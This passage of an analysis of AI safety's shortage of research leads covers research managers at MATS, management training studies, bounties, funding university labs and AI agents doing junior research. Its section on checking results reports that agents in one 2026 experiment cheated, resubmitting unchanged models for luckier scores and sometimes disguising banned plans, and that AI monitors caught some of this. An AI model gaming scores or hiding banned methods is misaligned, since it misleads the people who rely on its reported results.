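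The mentors' answers are the most relevant to the shortage of leads. Mentors reported gaining 8.9 productive hours each over ten weeks, which is less than an hour a week. The total was about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's full-time work. So research managers freed only a small amount of senior researchers' time in this programme.

Fifty-seven percent of mentors said they probably wouldn't have given the same support themselves, which helps explain this result. In those cases, the manager mostly gave fellows help they would otherwise have gone without, which is useful but doesn't save mentors time. A manager could save more time in a small organisation where the founder has to do all the coaching, because that founder spends much more time on it than a mentor who meets a fellow once a week.

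MATS also couldn't use the saved time to add places that winter because it was short of money. Most mentors had fewer fellows than they had asked for. Rocket and colleagues expected managers to help mentors take more fellows once there was more funding. That seems plausible for the 20% of mentors who said another fellow would take time from their existing ones. But almost all mentors said another fellow would slow down their own projects, and a research manager can't do those projects for them.

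Fellows and mentors together valued research managers' help at about $184,000. If each manager had six fellows, as in Filan's example, MATS would have needed about ten managers. At the middle of MATS's current Berkeley pay range, ten managers would cost about $300,000 for ten weeks. The comparison is rough because managers did other work for MATS and students put a low price on their own time, but it suggests that the case for many more research managers is weaker than it seems from fellows' warm comments.

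Limited research experience may make research managers less effective. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that more research experience would improve the manager's work. Yet every mentor who answered wanted a manager again, and all but one wanted the same person. The mentors seem to have been satisfied with the coaching but wanted managers with better technical judgement.

### Management training in other workplaces

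It is hard to tell whether training improves managers by comparing organisations that provide it with those that don't, because a company that pays for courses may also treat its staff better in other ways (Kellogg Insight, *Do manager training programs boost companies' productivity*). Researchers therefore prefer to assign training at random.

Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2023), in *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training*, tested training in soft skills, such as dealing with people, for supervisors on production lines. They asked middle managers to recommend supervisors for the training, then chose at random among those with similar recommendations. Training raised productivity by 12% among supervisors with weaker recommendations, compared with similar untrained supervisors, but had no effect on the productivity of the most highly recommended.

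The middle managers wanted to keep their best supervisors, because when one left they had to cover the gap and train a replacement. They weren't badly informed or playing favourites. Supervisors who received the training were 15% less likely to quit, and the effect was strongest among those who had been highly recommended.

An AI safety organisation might make the same choice and send its most admired researcher on a management course, when an awkward but capable colleague would gain more. The effect may also differ in size, because a factory can count what each line produces every day, whereas a research team may not know for months whether better supervision helped. Soft-skills training also doesn't teach research taste. Even the lower rate of quitting would add little to growth, which would rise from about 20% to 21% in the model with a two-year delay if 15% fewer leads left each year.

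Laboratory heads are a closer comparison, because universities also promote people for their research and then expect them to manage. Courses for them exist but are hard to find in some places. Laursen's *Learning to lead a lab* describes Samara Reck-Peterson, a cell biologist at Harvard who practised a difficult conversation on a course in 2009 and felt prepared when she later had to hold one in her own laboratory. Most participants said they learned useful skills, but people who seek out a course and pay for it may be unusually keen to improve.

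The University of California, San Francisco has trained over 1,500 scientists and clinicians in nine years, or about 170 a year, through its course *People Manager Skills for Research Mentors*. One institution can therefore train more research supervisors than most AI safety organisations have staff, though these figures don't measure how much the participants improved.

The journal *Nature* took up the problem in 2017 with 16 meetings and workshops at universities in the United States and Europe, according to MIT Professional Education's *Values-Based Leadership*. A survey of scientists followed. Such surveys can show that laboratories have unhappy staff and untrained leaders, but not that a course would help.

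A trial due to end on 31 December 2026 may provide better evidence, though no results have been published yet. *Evaluating the Impact of Management and Leadership Training for PIs* (Akerlof, Garg and Stegmann, 2025) is the registration for the trial, which has 400 laboratories. The heads of 200 get three months' access to short videos and other material on delegation, conflict, mentoring and recruitment, and the rest get none. The trial will measure laboratory members' mental health, career plans and opinions of their leader. If training improves these, it might help AI safety groups keep more of their staff, but the trial won't measure whether the laboratories chose better experiments.

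The Sloan Foundation (2023) granted $250,000 for a study at Berkeley that should provide more direct evidence, because it looks at scientists' productivity as well as their well-being. So far, there is reasonable evidence that courses can improve how some people manage, but almost none that they produce research leads.

### How long each route takes

The table gives rough estimates of how many months it takes from starting a search to having someone who does the job well. The estimates are based on judgement, not measurement.

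| Route | Research lead | Mentor | Research manager | Senior operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attract someone with both skill and context | 3–12 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–8 |
| Hire someone with the skill from outside the field | 6–24 | 3–6 | 3–6 | 6–12 |
| Promote a promising employee | 24–60 | 12–36 | 3–6 | 12–36 |
| Train a newcomer with little experience | 36–72 | 24–48 | 6–12 | 24–48 |

The figures for research managers are the best supported. MATS closed applications on 20 October for a January start, and the coach it first rejected had an offer three months later. The upper limit for attracting a senior operator comes from one candidate's eight-month process, which a more decisive employer could shorten. Mentors who already lead research can start quickly because they keep their jobs and a fellowship does the organising.

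The estimates for research leads are much less certain. A newcomer who takes the doctorate Gleave suggested may still need time in a team before leading one, although some people, such as Hobbhahn, need much less preparation. Outsiders vary even more. A professor who brings an existing research group could start within six months, while an engineer who has managed products but never research might not be ready after two years.

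Organisations can shorten the delay by hiring people who need less preparation, but this leaves them fewer candidates. In the growth model, if organisations hire outsiders equal to 10% of their leads each year and all can lead at once, the number of leads grows by about 26% a year. With twice as many outsiders who each need two years to prepare, it grows by about 28%. The difference is small, and the model leaves out the time existing leads would have to spend on the people who aren't ready. But an employer who has spent eight months looking for someone with perfect context could have used those months to teach a good outsider.

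## Ways to do more research with fewer supervisors

An organisation that can't find another research lead could try to get more from the one it has. It could pay outsiders for finished answers, give part of a mentor's work to someone else, or let AI systems run the experiments. Donors could also pay university groups that already have a lead.

### Paying for answers

In late 2025, shortly before he started as a MATS fellow, Boyd Kane proposed that AI safety researchers post open questions on a public website and that funders attach money to them. Anyone could do the research and claim the bounty, and any number of people could work on the same question at once. Kane doubted that more fellowships could absorb all the good applicants, because each fellow needs regular one-to-one time with a mentor. Anthropic's fellowship had just taken 32 people from over 2,000 applicants.

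Researchers would also learn a little research taste from a bounty. Kane had left some questions alone because he feared they were dead ends for reasons he couldn't see. If Anthropic offered $10,000 for an answer to one of them, he would know that experienced people thought it was worth several months of work.

Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, replied that bounties would not relieve the shortage of mentors because checking the answers takes too long. He also thought it was hard to write a question that is both important and precise enough. He expected an hour of his time at MATS to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties.

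A rough calculation supports him. Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme got a median of two hours a week from their mentor, according to Rocket and colleagues, or 20 hours over ten weeks. If a bounty takes five hours to write and each serious answer takes three hours to judge, a bounty with ten answers would take 35 hours of the researcher's time, perhaps for one good paper, and the nine other entrants would learn little. With five answers, it would take as long as mentoring one fellow. Nanda is an unusually experienced mentor, though, and a researcher who dislikes weekly meetings might do better with bounties.

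Kane suggested a prediction market to avoid the judging. An organisation would bet that no paper on its question will reach a certain number of citations. A team with a good answer would bet the other way just before publishing, and would collect the organisation's stake if its paper reached that number. But one commenter pointed out that citations favour people who already have academic contacts. The team might also wait a year for its money.

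Someone who wanted to do more technical safety research had a more practical objection. They would work for nine months on a grant of £40,000 a year with a likely bounty of £20,000, or £50,000 in all. They wouldn't do the same work for a likely bounty of £60,000 alone, because they would be broke if they failed or another team published first. An investor could pay their salary in return for most of the bounty, but would first have to judge whether the researcher was likely to succeed, which is a grantmaker's job, and the field is short of grantmakers too.

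Bounties work better when the answer is easy to check. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied rewards for people who find faults in powerful AI systems and thought such rewards were probably worth trying. A company can usually confirm a fault by repeating the steps that produced it. A new organisation might use small bounties for software or for repeating published experiments, and might meet good recruits that way. It would still need a research lead to write the questions.

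### Dividing a mentor's work

MATS already separates research advice from the rest of supervision. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a coach in its London office, says that fellows and mentors by default meet for half an hour a week and discuss only the research, while a coach does everything else.

The table shows how many fellows a mentor could take with eight hours a week to spare.

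| Mentor's time for each fellow | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|
| 3 hours a week, the average in winter 2023–24 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 hours a week, the median in winter 2023–24 | 4 |
| 1 hour a week, half for the meeting and half for reading | 8 |
| 30 minutes a week, for the meeting alone | 16 |

Hiring research managers could be one of the cheapest ways to add supervision. If a research manager cut the time a mentor spends on each fellow from two hours to one, the mentor could take eight fellows instead of four. At six fellows per manager, eight fellows would need one and a third managers, which would cost about $40,000 for ten weeks at the middle of MATS's current Berkeley pay range. That is $10,000 for each of the four extra places, before stipends and desks.

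Mentors reported a much smaller saving, an average of 8.9 hours over ten weeks, which is less than half of what one fellow needs. If mentors had spent all 130 hours they gained on more fellows, MATS could have added six to its cohort of 63 at the median of two hours a week per fellow, or four at the average of three. To double the number of fellows, mentors would have to give each one much less time than they did that winter.

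Nobody seems to have tested whether fellows would do equally good research with half as much of their mentor's time. In a survey of its alumni, MATS found that the mentors who added less value generally had very little time. One fellow in the winter programme, whose meetings had shrunk to 20 or 30 minutes a week by the end, reported getting almost no help with the project. Another, whose mentor knew only the outline of the project, enjoyed the freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved.

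A research manager can even increase a mentor's workload. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues about replacing group meetings with individual ones because of feedback the manager passed on from the fellows. Another said that the manager's weekly conversations with the fellow had revealed problems that the mentor would have noticed much later or not at all. This evidence suggests that research managers improve supervision more than they reduce the time it takes.

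Other fellows may save a mentor more time. In the alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The fellow whose mentor knew only the outline got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. A new organisation can easily copy this by having researchers work in pairs and share an office with other groups. Colleagues will then answer some of the questions that would otherwise go to the lead.

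MATS hasn't used research managers to give each mentor more fellows, and by summer 2026 it had almost as many mentors as fellows. Mentors may also be committing to more than ten or twelve weeks, because over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring, according to MATS's call for autumn 2026 applications. Meetings usually become less frequent during an extension, but a mentor who takes one more fellow should expect to advise them for most of a year.

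### Laboratories that already have leads

A donor who persuades a university research group to work on AI safety gets a lead and a team who already have some experience of working together. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, argues that AI safety funders mostly wait for applications, and should instead approach established groups and ask what they would need in order to change direction. Its model is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American military research in the Second World War.

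In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but the government's uranium committee achieved little. When British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons, the committee's chairman put their report in his safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to America to press the case in person. Meanwhile, Vannevar Bush got money and authority from Roosevelt for a research agency. He recruited the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the president of the National Academy of Sciences and a dean at Caltech, who could approach the country's leading physicists directly. The agency then gave research contracts to universities and companies, so it could use experienced research leaders instead of having to train new ones.

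This shows that a country can redirect its scientists quickly, but Bush had advantages that no AI safety donor has. The country was preparing for war and then fighting one, so scientists were willing to drop their own research. Much of the work also had a clear test, such as whether a radar set detected an aircraft, which much AI safety research lacks. The essay describes how Bush recruited people but doesn't compare his contracts with other ways of organising the research.

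A donor may also find that a group accepts the money but stays close to its old subject. The essay's example is verification, which means checking whether companies or states are keeping to an AI agreement. Researchers in this small area have borrowed a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which people cheat only if they expect to get away with it. The essay reports no public sign that an AI safety funder had ever asked the two to do more of this work, although a private approach would have left no trace. The UK's Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, but most of their projects are about subjects such as watermarks, backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard to solve, and only one is explicitly about verification.

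Doctoral students slow the change as well. A professor can't easily give a student a new thesis topic halfway through. If a group has five students and one finishes each year, a professor who gives safety topics only to new students will need five years to move the whole group over. A grant for two postdoctoral researchers would bring results sooner, though the professor would still have to learn enough to supervise them.

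Funders can reduce how much a professor new to AI safety has to learn by dividing up the problem. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute starts from a broad claim that a system is safe and breaks it into smaller problems for people to work on in parallel. A theorist can then prove one result without knowing much about the rest of the field. The institute's team provides the context and the professor supervises the research. This makes good use of the few people who can do both, but they still have to choose the smaller problems and check that the finished results support the original claim.

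Funding existing laboratories is probably the fastest way to add supervised researchers to AI safety. It does less for new organisations, because the funded research can be done without them. A founder without a research lead benefits only if a professor from one of these laboratories agrees to advise or join the new group.

### AI agents as junior researchers

AI systems could do the work of juniors, which would leave a lead with fewer people to supervise. But they could also produce so many results that the lead has more to check. They would affect the shortage most if they could replace some of the lead's own judgement.

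The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. Some teams at AI companies were already moving to AI agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted it, and someone later had to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who originate research agendas to become more valuable within two years. These were opinions, and the most specific were about engineering, but two experiments in 2026 tested AI agents on research.

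In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in AI models to fix, including deception, hallucination and telling users what they want to hear. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried and build on their code.

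The score combined three to five tests. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. With two tests, a method that closed 50% of one gap and 8% of the other would score 20% (the square root of 0.5 × 0.08), compared with an ordinary average of 29%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

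For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on a method. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Five agents cost $960 for 48 hours (roughly $4 an hour each), plus the cost of the chips, while a single researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

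In 30 further runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So for problems of this kind, agents may not need an experienced research lead to suggest methods. But they depended on published research, which they read at the start of every run. Almost all their methods for one fault, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, built on the same published approach.

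However, people had already done most of a research lead's job. They decided which faults mattered, found tests that measured them, banned shortcuts and defined success. An organisation that wants to study a danger nobody can measure yet would have to do this work before the agents could start.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that have no automatic score. They gave the agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an author of each paper to grade the result as a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for their own running costs and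 a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, giving them two and one out of six. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on these ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. On the question about personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

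Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. A good research lead would have used such reviews to decide whether to start again. The agents instead added caveats, narrowed their claims and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less generous to another approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But when the researchers repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these results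 may not hold for long.

The two experiments fit what employers told MATS. Agents can do much of a junior researcher's work with little advice on methods if they have a good measure of success. When they lacked one, they did poorly at recognising weak results and dropping bad approaches, which is the judgement that organisations most want from a research lead. The evidence that agents can replace junior work is therefore much better than the evidence that they can replace leads, though it comes from a narrow set of tasks.

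### More results to check

Agents that replace juniors can still take up a lead's time. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, a lead would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read them all. Chen and colleagues relied instead on test scores and AI monitors. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of cases, though they may have missed some. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but a few had tried to disguise a banned plan. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no test scores, and an expert needs days to grade work of that kind.

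*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this checking will become more difficult. AI developers train their models partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals a test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so ten results that agree may be little better evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, are making an argument about future systems, not reporting a measurement. But they worry most about deciding what a result means for a real system and combining many results into one judgement, which are both tasks for a research lead.

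AI tools could make supervision scarcer. To extend the earlier example, suppose a lead has 20 hours a week to supervise five juniors, who each need two hours for checking results and two for deciding what to do next. If AI tools let each junior produce twice as many results, checking takes four hours instead of two. Each junior then needs six hours, so the lead can supervise only three properly. Those three produce as much as six did before, so the team gets more done but has room for two fewer juniors.

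If AI reviewers could halve the time needed to check each result, the lead could supervise all five juniors again, and they would produce as much as ten. Better checking tools would therefore help more than faster experiments. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are promising, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

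Some people want to spend heavily on automated research now. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should aim to give away between $1 billion and $50 billion a year over the next two to three years, and that ordinary grants can't grow fast enough to do this. Agents could use a lot of money without needing desks or mentors. But at $960 a run, $100 million would pay for about 100,000 runs like Chen and colleagues', excluding the cost of chips. Somebody would have to find worthwhile targets for all of them, and would probably run out of good ones long before spending the money.

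AI agents are most useful to a new organisation if its founder is already a good research lead. Such a founder could start with one colleague and a set of agents, and do work that might have taken a team of five a few years ago. This would save salaries and months of hiring, and the founder would spend less time on coaching. If the founder can't tell whether an experiment is sound, using agents would mostly lead to more flawed experiments.

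If many organisations worked this way, fewer juniors would learn to be leads, so the number of leads would grow more slowly. In the growth model with a two-year delay, cutting the number of juniors per lead from five to two and a half reduces growth in the number of leads from 20% a year to about 7%. Organisations could make up for this by giving each remaining junior more responsibility and more of the lead's time, but an organisation rushing to publish has little reason to.
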